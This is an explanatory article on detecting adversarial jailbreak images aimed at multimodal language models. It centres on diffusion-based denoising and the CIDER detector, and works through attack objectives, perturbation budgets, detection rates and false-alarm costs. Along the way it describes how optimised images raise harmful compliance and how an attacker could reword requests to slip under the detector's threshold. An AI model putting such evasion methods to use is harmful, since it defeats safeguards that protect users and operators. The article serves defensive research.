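# Detecting adversarial jailbreak images by denoising or regenerating them with diffusion models

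## What is an adversarial jailbreak image, and what does a diffusion model do to it?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Early jailbreaks were text, such as a role-play wrapped around a forbidden question. Attackers can also use images against multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. To make an adversarial jailbreak image, an attacker uses optimisation to compute a pattern of pixel changes (an adversarial perturbation) that makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests typed next to the image. To a person, the image may look like an ordinary photograph with some grain.

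One family of defences passes each incoming image through a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to remove Gaussian noise step by step and is used in many text-to-image programs. The hope is that this cleaning damages the adversarial pattern but not the picture. Some systems compare the image before and after cleaning and flag it if too much has changed, while others let the multimodal model answer from the cleaned copy. Another variant generates a new image from the multimodal model's description of the original and checks how the two images differ. How well these defences can work depends on what the pattern is and how noise affects it. Noise disrupts the pattern less than its effect on individual pixels would suggest.

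### From pixels to the language model

A language model works on vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of adding images. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors, a network called a projector converts those into the kind of vector the language model uses for words, and the language model processes image and text together. In MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 token positions.

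An encoder represents an image or a text as a vector called its embedding. The standard way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the image and text encoders have been trained to place matching pictures and captions close together, cosine similarity roughly measures closeness in meaning. A photograph of a dog, for example, should score higher with "a dog" than with "a tax return". But this link between similarity and meaning is learned, and an attacker can break it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes inputs that look harmless but have embeddings that line up with an unrelated concept.

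Images also give an attacker far more possible inputs to choose from than text does. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculate that an image, which takes up 32 input positions in MiniGPT-4, has about 10^362507 possible pixel combinations, compared with 10^128 for 32 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand. The fact that pixel values vary almost smoothly probably matters more than the number of combinations. It lets an attacker with access to the model compute, for every pixel at once, which direction of change makes a harmful answer more likely. In text, the attacker can only swap one token for another. When Qi and colleagues ran a text version of their attack, it took roughly 12 times the computation and was weaker, though they caution that better search methods for text may narrow the gap.

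### What the attacker optimises

The objective that Qi and colleagues used fits on one line. Choose the image x′ that minimises

−log p(y₁ | x′) − log p(y₂ | x′) − … − log p(yₘ | x′), with x′ in B.

Here y₁ to yₘ are samples of harmful text, p(y | x′) is the probability that the model produces the text y given the input x′, and B is the set of images the attacker allows. The negative logarithm of a probability falls as the probability rises, so the attacker's best image is the one in B that makes the harmful samples most likely.

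That formula doesn't include any particular request. The samples were 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general. The researchers then paired the finished image with 40 harmful instructions of four kinds, collected ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4 and judged them by hand. The table gives the share of answers that followed the harmful instruction.

| Kind of instruction | Harmless image | Perturbation of at most 16/255 | No limit on the perturbation |
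|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Malice towards humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

With a harmless picture (left-hand column), MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the violent and criminal instructions. The attack raised compliance by 30 percentage points, even though the 66 sentences contained no instructions for crimes. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, a technique in which developers adapt a frozen model to a task by optimising its input. A few samples of bad behaviour seem to be enough to make the model generally compliant, so one image can serve for many requests. More thorough safety training did not prevent this. A version of the model LLaVA, built on the more heavily safety-trained LLaMA-2-Chat, continued 9.2% of a set of provocative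 prompts in a toxic way without the attack and 52.3% with it.

The set B sets the perturbation budget, which limits the perturbation's size. The most common limit caps the change to each colour value separately. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8. The convention comes from research on image classifiers, where the attacker wants a change that people overlook. Qi and colleagues point out that a user who uploads a jailbreak image has nobody to hide it from, so they tested budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, as well as no budget at all. Some defences assume small perturbations, but this attacker doesn't have to keep them small.

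Other jailbreak images contain no optimised pattern. The attacker writes the forbidden request into the picture as legible text, a method known as FigStep, or puts harmful wording next to a related photograph. Xu and colleagues note that software that reads text in images can catch these attacks but fails on optimised perturbations, which contain no text. Roughly the reverse is true of a diffusion model, since any faithful cleaning would preserve the harmful content.

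### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, as in the table above and in attacks on any open model. Attackers on a closed service can instead query it many times and learn from its answers, or optimise an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. The second approach is called a transfer attack, and its success varies widely. In tests by Qi and colleagues, images made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same underlying language model, Vicuna, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on the LLaMA-2 version of LLaVA. These figures are for the best of four attack variants. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier optimised images transfer poorly because they overfit to the model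 they were made on, and claims much stronger transfer for a newer method.

An adaptive attacker designs the attack with the defence in mind. For a diffusion-based defence, this usually means optimising the image through both the cleaning step and the multimodal model. An attacker who has all the multimodal model's weights but doesn't know that a diffusion model processes the images first is a white-box attacker, but not an adaptive one. Tests with ready-made images measure protection against people who reuse other people's files. This protection is useful because a single universal image can spread online to users with no expertise, but the tests provide little evidence about protection against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

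### Adding noise and taking it away

The cleaning procedure that most of this work builds on is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* to protect image classifiers. It has a noising half and a denoising half. The noising half is a single formula:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The incoming image is x, and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn independently for every colour value. The noise level t* runs from 0 to 1 and determines α, which falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. As α falls, the image fades and the noise gets stronger. At t* = 1, less than one per cent of the original contrast remains, and a diffusion model starting from there would generate a different picture. Purification starts from a much smaller t* so that the outlines and the subject are preserved.

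The denoising half proceeds in small steps because it has no such shortcut. At each step, a neural network takes the noisy image and its current noise level and estimates which direction of change would make the image more typical of the natural images it was trained on, with that much noise added. The program moves the image slightly in that direction, adds a little fresh noise, lowers the noise level and repeats until the level reaches zero. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so denoising from t* = 0.1 takes a hundred steps. Because the noise is random, two passes over the same image give slightly different results.

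This should remove an attack because, with enough noise, attacked and clean images become almost indistinguishable, and the denoiser would then treat them alike. Nie and colleagues prove that as t* rises, the distributions of noised attacked images and noised clean images can only move closer together in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The theorem does not establish how much of a given pattern is left at a given t*. Their second result bounds the distance between the cleaned image and the true clean one by the full size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not settle whether the pattern survives. In the derivation, the rescaling part of the denoising pass restores the perturbation to its original size, underneath the noise, so any removal has to come from what the network has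 learned about natural images.

Raising t* as a precaution removes more of an image's content, which can make unattacked images harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one classifier that Nie and colleagues tested labelled 91.0% of unattacked images correctly after cleaning at t* = 0.075 and 89.0% at t* = 0.1.

### How large the noise is beside the perturbation

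The usual noise schedule makes the comparison concrete. The rate of noising, β, rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20 as t goes from 0 to 1. These are the values in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), and *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) restates them along with the pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1. The factor α is e raised to minus the area under β up to t*. For t* = 0.1, the level that Nie and colleagues chose for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the sum is short:

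- area under β: ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1095
- α = e^(−0.1095) ≈ 0.90
- standard deviation of the noise: √(1 − α) ≈ 0.32

A change of 8/255 of the pixel range is about 0.063 on a scale two units wide, so the noise is about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker may make to any one value. Suppose an observer knew the clean image exactly and had to guess from one noised value whether the attacker had raised or lowered it by the full amount. The observer would be right about 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

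But after enough tosses, you can tell a coin that lands heads 57% of the time from a fair one. The noise is independent from one value to the next, so it largely cancels when many values are added up, while the attacker's changes all belong to one pattern and add up in full. Across n values, the pattern stands out from the noise by about 0.18 × √n standard deviations. That is nearly 6 for a thousand values and about 70 for the roughly 150,000 colour values of a 224 by 224 picture, so an observer who knew what to look for could hardly miss it.

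These figures are an upper limit on what could get through, because an image encoder isn't tuned to the pattern in that way and heavy noise also disturbs its output. Still, the optimisation selected the pattern because the encoder and the language model respond to the combined effect of its many small changes. The denoiser then acts on the noisy image, and it is most likely to remove whatever looks unlike a natural image, such as fine speckle. Smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels look more like shading. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that this is the weakness, because cleaning dilutes large changes to individual pixels but a perturbation that accounts for the links between neighbouring pixels can survive. Xu and colleagues found that denoising weakened the attack, but many harmful requests still succeeded, even though the images were made without a diffusion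 model in mind.

Larger perturbations, which jailbreak attackers can use, are also harder to mask with noise. A limit of 64/255 allows a change of 0.50 on the same scale, which is more than the noise at t* = 0.1. To make the noise five times as large as what remains of the perturbation, a defender would have to raise t* to about 0.44. At that level, the image keeps 37% of its contrast, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.93, and the diffusion model would have to invent much of the fine detail.

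### Two uses for the cleaned image

A defender can use the cleaned copy for purification or detection. In purification, the multimodal model answers from the copy and never receives the original. This doesn't require deciding whether the image was an attack, but every user gets an answer based on a slightly altered image. In detection, the defender uses the copy only for comparison. CIDER, a detector by Xu and colleagues, refuses the request if the image's similarity to the typed text drops too far after denoising. Otherwise, it passes the original image to the model. This avoids altering honest users' images, but some of their requests are wrongly refused.

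Purification and detection both fail if the adversarial pattern survives the cleaning intact, because the purified copy still carries it and a detector that looks for change finds little. They differ when the cleaning removes only part of the pattern. Removing half may change the image enough for a detector to refuse it, while under purification the model still receives the other half. But if an attacker keeps the measured change below the detector's threshold, the model receives the original image with the full pattern.

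## How does a detector use the change in image-text similarity after denoising?

CIDER, short for Cross-modality Information Detector, is a program that runs in front of a multimodal model and checks each image together with the text typed beside it. Xu and colleagues published it in November 2024 in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The program bases its verdict on the similarity shift, the amount by which denoising lowers the image's similarity to the text:

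shift = cos(text, original image) − cos(text, denoised image)

A positive shift means denoising has made the image less similar to the text. The method can work only if the shift is usually large for attack images and small for ordinary ones.

### The procedure

For a single request, CIDER goes through four steps:

1. It computes one embedding for the text and one for the image, using the encoders of LLaVA-v1.5-7B.
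2. It denoises the image for up to 350 iterations and computes a new image embedding every 50 iterations.
3. At each of these checkpoints, it calculates the similarity shift.
4. If the shift exceeds a threshold τ at any checkpoint, it returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise, it sends the text and the original image to the multimodal model.

Only seven checkpoints matter, since nothing has changed at iteration 0. A refusal requires only one shift to cross τ, so the rule is equivalent to comparing τ with the largest of the seven shifts.

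CIDER measures similarity with LLaVA's encoders even when it protects a different model, such as MiniGPT-4 or GPT-4V. It needs no access to the protected model, so a developer can add it to a closed service. Detection therefore depends on an image optimised against another model also having an unusual embedding in LLaVA's encoders. Xu and colleagues expect this to hold because similar attacks leave similar noise patterns.

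The source of the text embedding is less clear. Xu and colleagues mention LLaVA's text encoder, but the typical multimodal model they describe has no separate text encoder. They also don't specify which layer supplies the text vector or how they combine the token vectors into one. These details matter because the comparison is informative only if training has aligned the image and text vectors.

Xu and colleagues also describe the denoising step ambiguously. They use a diffusion denoiser that Nichol and Dhariwal published in 2021. The text of their paper describes one run of 350 iterations that produces an intermediate image every 50 iterations, but their pseudo-code starts again from the original image for each checkpoint, with the number of iterations as a setting. They don't say whether the program adds Gaussian noise first, as DiffPure does.

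CIDER's "350 iterations" may refer to a noise level rather than a number of operations, though this is only an inference from its running time. CIDER adds about one second to a request, so 350 successive passes through a network would each have to take less than 3 milliseconds, which would be very fast for a diffusion network working on photographs. Such a network can also estimate the clean image from a noised one in a single jump, with some loss of quality. Seven jumps from seven noise levels would fit into a second much more easily.

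If it is right, and if the denoiser uses a thousand-step version of the noise schedule from the previous section, the checkpoints run from t* = 0.05 to t* = 0.35. At t* = 0.05, the image keeps 99% of its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.17. At t* = 0.35, it keeps 53% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.85, enough to visibly change an ordinary photograph. Added noise would also make the verdict partly random, so an image-text pair close to the threshold could pass on one run and fail on the next.

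### Why an attack image should move away from the text

Xu and colleagues claim that an optimised image gets past the model's safety training because it carries the harmful content of the typed request in visual form. Its embedding should therefore lie closer to the request than an ordinary photograph's would. Denoising damages the pattern that carries this content, which lowers the image's similarity to the request towards that of an ordinary photograph. An ordinary photograph has no such pattern, so denoising should hardly change its similarity to the request.

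A little geometry shows which changes the shift can register. Scale all embeddings to length 1 and call them t for the text, o for the original image and d for the denoised image. Cosine similarity is then the dot product, and

shift = t·o − t·d = t·(o − d)

The vector o − d represents the movement of the image embedding during denoising. Its dot product with t measures only the movement along the text direction, so if the embedding moves at right angles to t, the shift is zero however far it moves. The shift also can't exceed the length of o − d, which equals √(2 − 2 o·d). If the original and denoised images have a cosine similarity of 0.98, no text can produce a shift above 0.20. Most texts will produce far less, because with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given movement.

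When denoising removes the grain from a holiday photograph, the loss probably has little to do with the user's question, so it should have little effect on the image-text similarity. A direct comparison of the original and denoised images would count all of the loss. The drawback of using image-text similarity is that whether CIDER flags an image also depends on the text.

### The pilot study

Before building the detector, Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a small set of examples. They took 40 harmful requests in seven categories from the validation set of HarmBench, a standard collection for testing whether models refuse such requests. They paired each request with five adversarial images, made with Qi and colleagues' method, and with five clean photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. This gave 200 adversarial pairs and 200 clean pairs.

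For any given request, the adversarial images were almost always more similar to it than the clean ones were. But when pooled across all 40 requests, the similarity scores of the two groups overlapped so much that a single cut-off would have separated them poorly.

These two findings can both be true if we model the similarity between a request and an image as the sum of three parts: a level a that depends on the wording of the request, a level b that depends on the picture, and an amount h that the attack adds. If a varies between requests by more than h, a clean image paired with a request with a high a can easily reach the same similarity as an adversarial image paired with a request with a low a. Comparing two images under the same request removes a, so the attack's contribution becomes visible.

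A working detector can't make that comparison because it receives only one image, without a clean counterpart, so CIDER uses a denoised copy instead. Subtracting the copy's similarity from the received image's similarity removes *a*, since the text is the same, and most of *b*, since the picture is nearly the same. The remainder is the part of *h* that denoising removed, plus the effect of any changes denoising made to the picture itself.

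As denoising went on, the adversarial images became steadily less similar to the harmful requests, while the similarity of the clean images varied less. The two groups' distributions were therefore easier to tell apart using the change in similarity than using the raw similarity. Yet many of the denoised adversarial images still worked as jailbreaks, so denoising had removed only some of h. This is a reason to refuse flagged requests rather than answer them using the cleaned image.

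### Setting the threshold

To choose τ, Xu and colleagues used pairs of clean images and harmful requests. They defined the passing rate r as

r = (number of clean pairs with a shift below τ) / (number of clean pairs)

and then picked τ to give the r they wanted. A higher τ lets more clean pairs through but also more attacks. They tried passing rates from 80% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, plotted the detection rate against the false positive rate and settled on 95%. They don't report the resulting value of τ, so another team would have to calibrate its own.

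A passing rate of 95% means a false positive rate of 5% on clean photographs paired with harmful requests. It is odd to protect these pairs from refusal, since a service would want to refuse the requests anyway. Users are annoyed by errors on ordinary photographs with ordinary questions, but the calibration contains no such pairs, so their false positive rate could be different. A question such as "what is the dog carrying?" refers to details in the picture, and if denoising blurs them, the similarity may well fall further than it would for a request unrelated to the photograph. In later tests on ordinary tasks, the protected models' scores dropped by about 30%, though this doesn't measure how often they refused.

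The calibration also has to match the rule that the detector applies. If τ let 95% of clean pairs pass at each checkpoint taken separately, and the seven shifts were independent, about 30% of clean pairs (1 − 0.95⁷) would cross τ at least once. The shifts aren't independent, because successive denoised versions of a photograph resemble one another, so the real figure would probably be between 5% and 30%. It would be near 5% if clean shifts grew with more denoising, because the last shift would nearly always be the largest. To keep the overall figure at 5%, the detector's designer can record the largest of the seven shifts for each clean pair and set τ at the 95th percentile of those values.

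Xu and colleagues may have done that, but their formula contains only one denoised image and doesn't specify a checkpoint or a maximum. The formula is consistent with either a percentile of the maxima or a percentile of all the shifts pooled. The second would probably produce more false alarms than the nominal 5%.

### A worked example

The similarities in this table are invented, as is the threshold of 0.020. Requests A, B and C are three different harmful requests.

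| Denoising iterations | Clean photograph, request A | Adversarial image, request B | Same adversarial image, request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.241 | 0.232 | 0.205 |
| 50 | 0.240 | 0.226 | 0.204 |
| 100 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.203 |
| 150 | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.201 |
| 200 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.200 |
| 250 | 0.234 | 0.204 | 0.199 |
| 300 | 0.233 | 0.201 | 0.197 |
| 350 | 0.231 | 0.199 | 0.194 |
| **Largest shift** | **0.010** | **0.033** | **0.011** |

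Before denoising, the clean photograph has the highest similarity of the three, so a detector based on raw similarity would rank it as the most suspicious. Denoising changes its similarity by at most 0.241 − 0.231 = 0.010, which is below the threshold, so CIDER passes the photograph to the multimodal model. The model then has to refuse request A without CIDER's help, and its safety training should make it do so because the photograph contains no attack.

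After 150 denoising iterations, the adversarial image's similarity to request B has fallen by 0.019, just under the threshold. After 200 iterations it has fallen by 0.232 − 0.208 = 0.024, and CIDER refuses. Further iterations lower the similarity more but can't change the verdict.

With request C, the same file passes. Denoising doesn't involve the text, so the movement of the image's embedding, o − d, is the same as before. But t is different, and less of the movement lies along the new t. CIDER then gives the model the original image with its full adversarial pattern.

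### One file, different verdicts

Request C matters in practice because attackers can reuse one optimised image for many requests, and that image need not be equally close to every harmful question. An attacker can also reword a request, which changes t but not the image, and one who knows about the detector could search for wordings that keep the shift small.

CIDER's verdict therefore applies to an image-text pair, so a service can't check an uploaded image once and mark it as safe. If a user sends a picture with "describe this photo" and asks something harmful two messages later, CIDER has to run again to check the new question. Xu and colleagues define the procedure for a single image and a single text, so a developer would have to decide how much of a conversation to embed. A long harmless conversation around one harmful sentence could plausibly weaken that sentence's effect on the text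 embedding and shrink the change in similarity.

Using the text has some benefit. If an innocent user forwards an adversarial image with a harmless question, the similarity may change only slightly, and the user may still get an answer. A detector that examined only the image would reject it whatever the question.

### How far ten images go

The pilot's 400 pairs come from ten images, and pairs that share an image are not independent. If one clean photograph changes a lot under denoising, it can produce large shifts with many of the 40 requests. At a passing rate of 95%, only ten of the 200 clean pairs lie above the threshold, and all ten could come from a single photograph.

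Five photographs also give little information about photographs in general. Even if none of the five had caused a false alarm, as many as 45% of all photographs could still cause one, since at that rate five random draws would miss them all about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Adding more requests shows how the shift varies with the text, but doesn't give more information about photographs in general.

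Another weakness of the comparison between the two groups is that Xu and colleagues don't say whether the adversarial images were made from the same five ImageNet photographs. If they weren't, part of the difference in raw similarity may come from what the pictures show rather than from the perturbation. Comparing each adversarial image with its own unperturbed original would rule this out. It would also help to include photographs with the same amount of random noise, because a denoiser removes random grain too, so old or badly lit photographs might also produce large shifts.

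The pilot also doesn't establish why the adversarial images are closer to the harmful texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial images contain harmful information from the requests, but Qi and colleagues' method doesn't use the HarmBench requests at all. The images may have moved towards hostile or criminal language in general, which would fit the way they make models broadly compliant, or they may have moved closer to text of every kind. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations because every text in it was harmful. Pairing the same ten images with harmless questions would distinguish them. The adversarial images should be unusually close only to the harmful texts under the first explanation, and close to both kinds of text under the second. CIDER could catch these particular images either way, but the answer affects how far the method should extend to other attacks.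 For example, an attack that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure" doesn't need an image that resembles the topic.

### Attacks with nothing to remove

The change in similarity can reveal an attack only if denoising removes something from the image. It removes little when the attack writes the request into the image as legible text, as FigStep does. The text prompt that accompanies such an image is usually bland, so neither part of the calculation is likely to reflect the harmful request. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER to detect optimised perturbations and do not claim that it works on other attacks.

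A blank image can also weaken a model's refusals. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the laboratory that built CIDER, tested six multimodal models on 200 harmful HarmBench requests and scored the answers with two automatic judges. LLaVA-v1.5 gave harmful answers to about 29% of the requests when they came as text alone, and to 59% or 60%, depending on the judge, when a blank image was attached. With an adversarial image at a budget of 16/255, the rate was 58.5% or 60.5%, so on this model the optimised pattern added essentially nothing to the effect of attaching a picture. InstructBLIP gave harmful answers more often with the adversarial image (38% or 41%) than with the blank one (10.5% or 20%).

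CIDER's explanation fits InstructBLIP better than LLaVA-v1.5, because the perturbation does seem to cause the jailbreak on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA-v1.5, an attacker could do about as well with a blank image as with an adversarial one. Denoising would barely change a blank image, so the change in image-text similarity should stay close to zero and the request should reach the model.

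## How many attacks does that detector catch, and what does it cost?

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on 800 attack pairs they built from 160 HarmBench requests and adversarial images from Qi and colleagues' attack. CIDER flagged 79.69% of the pairs. They also ran JailGuard, an earlier detector that makes several altered copies of an input, has the protected model answer each one and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. JailGuard flagged 32.25% of attacks on InstructBLIP, 39.50% on LLaVA-v1.5, 69.50% on MiniGPT-4, 77.50% on Qwen-VL and 94.00% on GPT-4V. Its rate varies with the protected model's safety training, because a model that complies with every altered copy gives similar answers, and JailGuard then raises no alarm. CIDER has a single detection rate because it doesn't use the protected model.

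Any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more inputs, so detection rates are comparable only at equal false positive rates. Xu and colleagues give no false positive rate for JailGuard, and the only one they give for CIDER is the 5% they aimed for in the pilot.

The sample also seems to have been smaller than 800 pairs, because no whole number of pairs out of 800 gives 79.69%. But 510 out of 640 does, and 640 is 160 requests times four images. JailGuard's figures fit 400 or 800 pairs but not 640, so the two detectors may not have been tested on the same set. Whether the sample was 640 or 800 pairs, the main result comes from only four or five adversarial images.

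Two further tests varied the requests and the attack. CIDER caught 81.37% of 800 pairs built from 200 requests in RedTeam-2k, a collection of 2,000 harmful questions. It caught 93.87% of another 800 pairs made with ImgJP, an attack by Niu and colleagues that optimises the image to make the model give chosen answers. The ImgJP result shows that the similarity shift isn't limited to images optimised on Qi and colleagues' hateful sentences.

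### Missed attacks and harmful answers

With CIDER in place, the attack success rate in the main test fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-v1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. It was about 2% on InstructBLIP and 1% on Qwen-VL, where most of the attacks failed even without CIDER.

CIDER missed a fifth of the attacks, but a missed attack does harm only if the model then gives a harmful answer. Even without a defence, LLaVA-v1.5 gave no harmful answer to 40% of the pairs. If every pair CIDER missed was among that 40%, the attack success rate would be zero despite the misses.

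That would be very unlikely if CIDER missed pairs at random. The expected attack success would then be the undefended rate times the share of pairs missed, or 60% × 20.3% ≈ 12% for LLaVA-v1.5. The table shows the same comparison for all three tests.

| Test and model | Attack success, undefended | Pairs missed | Expected if misses were random | Reported with CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, LLaVA-v1.5 | 60% | 20.3% | 12.2% | 0% |
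| HarmBench, MiniGPT-4 | 57% | 20.3% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| RedTeam-2k, LLaVA-v1.5 | 29.9% | 18.6% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| RedTeam-2k, MiniGPT-4 | 43.8% | 18.6% | 8.2% | 15.6% |
| ImgJP, LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.0% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| ImgJP, MiniGPT-4 | 52.5% | 6.1% | 3.2% | 4.0% |

The ImgJP results are close to what random misses would give, but the RedTeam-2k results are not. CIDER's output doesn't depend on which model it protects, so both models should have received the same 149 missed pairs. MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 125 of them and LLaVA-v1.5 to 15.

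One possible reason is that CIDER measures similarity with LLaVA's encoders. An image that barely affects those encoders would produce a small shift, and it might also fail to jailbreak LLaVA while still working on MiniGPT-4. This doesn't fully explain the zero, though. Weng and colleagues' blank images drew harmful answers from LLaVA-v1.5 more than half the time, so even pairs with an ineffective pattern should often have succeeded. Xu and colleagues don't explain the result.

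Some of the differences may be variation between runs. JailGuard appeared to raise attack success slightly on GPT-4V, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, which a filter that only replaces answers with refusals cannot do.

### What honest users pay

CIDER added 1.02 seconds to each input, increasing the time LLaVA-v1.5 took to produce an answer of up to 300 tokens from 6.39 to 7.41 seconds. With JailGuard, the model took 53.21 seconds. CIDER's delay doesn't depend on the answer's length because the check finishes before the model starts generating its answer.

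The larger drawback was a drop of about 30% in overall scores on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary visual tasks on which GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1. Most of the loss was in recognition, knowledge and language generation. Scores for reading text, spatial awareness and mathematics changed little.

Each question that CIDER refuses lowers the score by whatever the model would have earned on it, from nothing for a wrong answer to a full point for a perfect one. A 30% fall in score therefore does not mean that CIDER refused 30% of the questions. The fall would equal the false positive rate only if the model would have scored as well, on average, on the refused questions as on the rest.

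The scores do give a rough lower limit on how many questions CIDER refused. With CIDER, the four open models' average MM-Vet score was 18.5 out of 100. If that is 30% below the undefended average, the models averaged about 26.4 without CIDER and lost nearly 8 points per hundred questions with it. One refusal can lose at most one point, so CIDER must have refused at least about 8% of the questions. This estimate assumes that GPT-4 scored refusals as zero, but even this lower limit exceeds the 5% that the threshold was supposed to allow.

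Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to CIDER's strictness, since it rejects any task whose image it flags, and they suggest using several thresholds for different kinds of content. Refusals do seem to be the cause, because nearly all of the loss disappeared when they let the models answer flagged requests from the denoised image. Strictness explains why each false alarm adds so much to the loss, but it doesn't explain why CIDER raised so many false alarms.

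The calibration on harmful requests is a plausible cause, since MM-Vet questions depend on details that denoising can blur. The heavy loss in recognition fits this explanation. Publishing the similarity shifts for the MM-Vet pairs would test it directly.

### When attacks are rare

Even a 5% false positive rate produces a large number of false alarms if most users are honest. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, which is an assumption rather than a measured rate. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless inputs. With 80% detection and 5% false positives:

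- real alarms: 0.80 × 100 = 80
- false alarms: 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995
- share of alarms that are real: 80 / 50,075 ≈ 0.16%

About one alarm in 626 is real, so an alarm would be very weak grounds for suspending an account. If CIDER only refuses the requests it flags, the service stops 80 attacks per million inputs but also refuses one harmless request in twenty. On a service where one input in a hundred is an attack, about 14% of alarms would be real.

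If the detector still caught 80% of attacks, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.008% for half of its alarms to be real at the original attack rate. The pilot could not have measured a rate that low, because it had only 200 clean pairs, and a single false alarm among them gives a rate of 0.5%.

A service could raise the threshold to flag fewer harmless inputs, but it would also catch fewer attacks, and a detector's average performance doesn't reliably show how many fewer. Researchers often summarise that performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals, found that a detector can have a high AUROC for a type of attack and still catch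 few examples of it at the low false positive rates that services need.

### Tests by other groups

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested CIDER on newer models, with harmless questions as the negative examples. The main test set contained 400 harmless image-question pairs from SEED-Bench, a general benchmark, and 400 harmful requests to which the group applied several attacks. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors against Qi and colleagues' attack. LoD is the group's own detector. Hidden states are the vectors a model's layers compute while processing an input.

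| Detector | What it examines | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Change in image-text similarity | 0.349 | 0.844 | 0.427 |
| JailGuard | Answers to altered copies | 0.723 | 0.536 | 0.902 |
| GradSafe | Gradients of the protected model | 0.768 | 0.987 | 0.904 |
| HiddenDetect | Hidden states | 0.993 | 0.744 | 0.977 |
| LoD | Hidden states | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

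CIDER did reasonably well on Qwen2.5-VL but worse than chance on the other two models, where it usually scored harmless pairs as more suspicious than attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 4.3% of the attacks on Qwen2.5-VL and none on LLaVA-1.6 or CogVLM. In the base-rate example, the Qwen2.5-VL result would mean about four real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so a smaller share of the alarms would be real than at the looser threshold.

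Liang and colleagues don't discuss why CIDER fell below chance, but the difference in negative examples could explain much of it. The pilot's clean pairs all contained harmful requests, whereas theirs were ordinary questions about photographs, which may well produce a larger shift than an attack does. When they took the harmless pairs from MM-Vet2, the successor to MM-Vet, CIDER's AUROC against the same attack fell further on all three models, to 0.298, 0.711 and 0.420.

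Liang and colleagues also may not have run CIDER as designed. The original detector uses LLaVA's encoders whatever model it protects, so identical inputs should get similar scores. Yet on HADES, an attack that comes with a ready-made dataset, CIDER's AUROC was 0.598 for LLaVA-1.6, 0.740 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.565 for CogVLM. They may have taken the embeddings from each protected model instead, in which case the poor results partly reflect their adaptation of CIDER.

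LoD's near-perfect scores also call for some caution because they come from its designers. It trains a simple classifier on each layer's hidden states to estimate whether the model represents the input as unsafe, then checks whether the pattern across layers differs from that of harmless inputs. Its training data includes no jailbreaks. LoD took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input, compared with 0.75 to 1.38 for CIDER. It needs access to the protected model's internals, which an outside developer doesn't have for a closed service.

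CIDER did better in a second independent test. In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model with the puzzling 0% result. On requests from MM-SafetyBench, CIDER cut the success rate of Qi and colleagues' attack from 51.0% to 11.2%. If it had missed a fifth of the attacks at random, roughly as its original detection rate predicts, about 10% of the requests would still have succeeded. The new result is close to that, which makes the reported 0% look less typical. CIDER did little about harmful requests without an image attack, reducing their success rate only from 38.2% to 32.6%.

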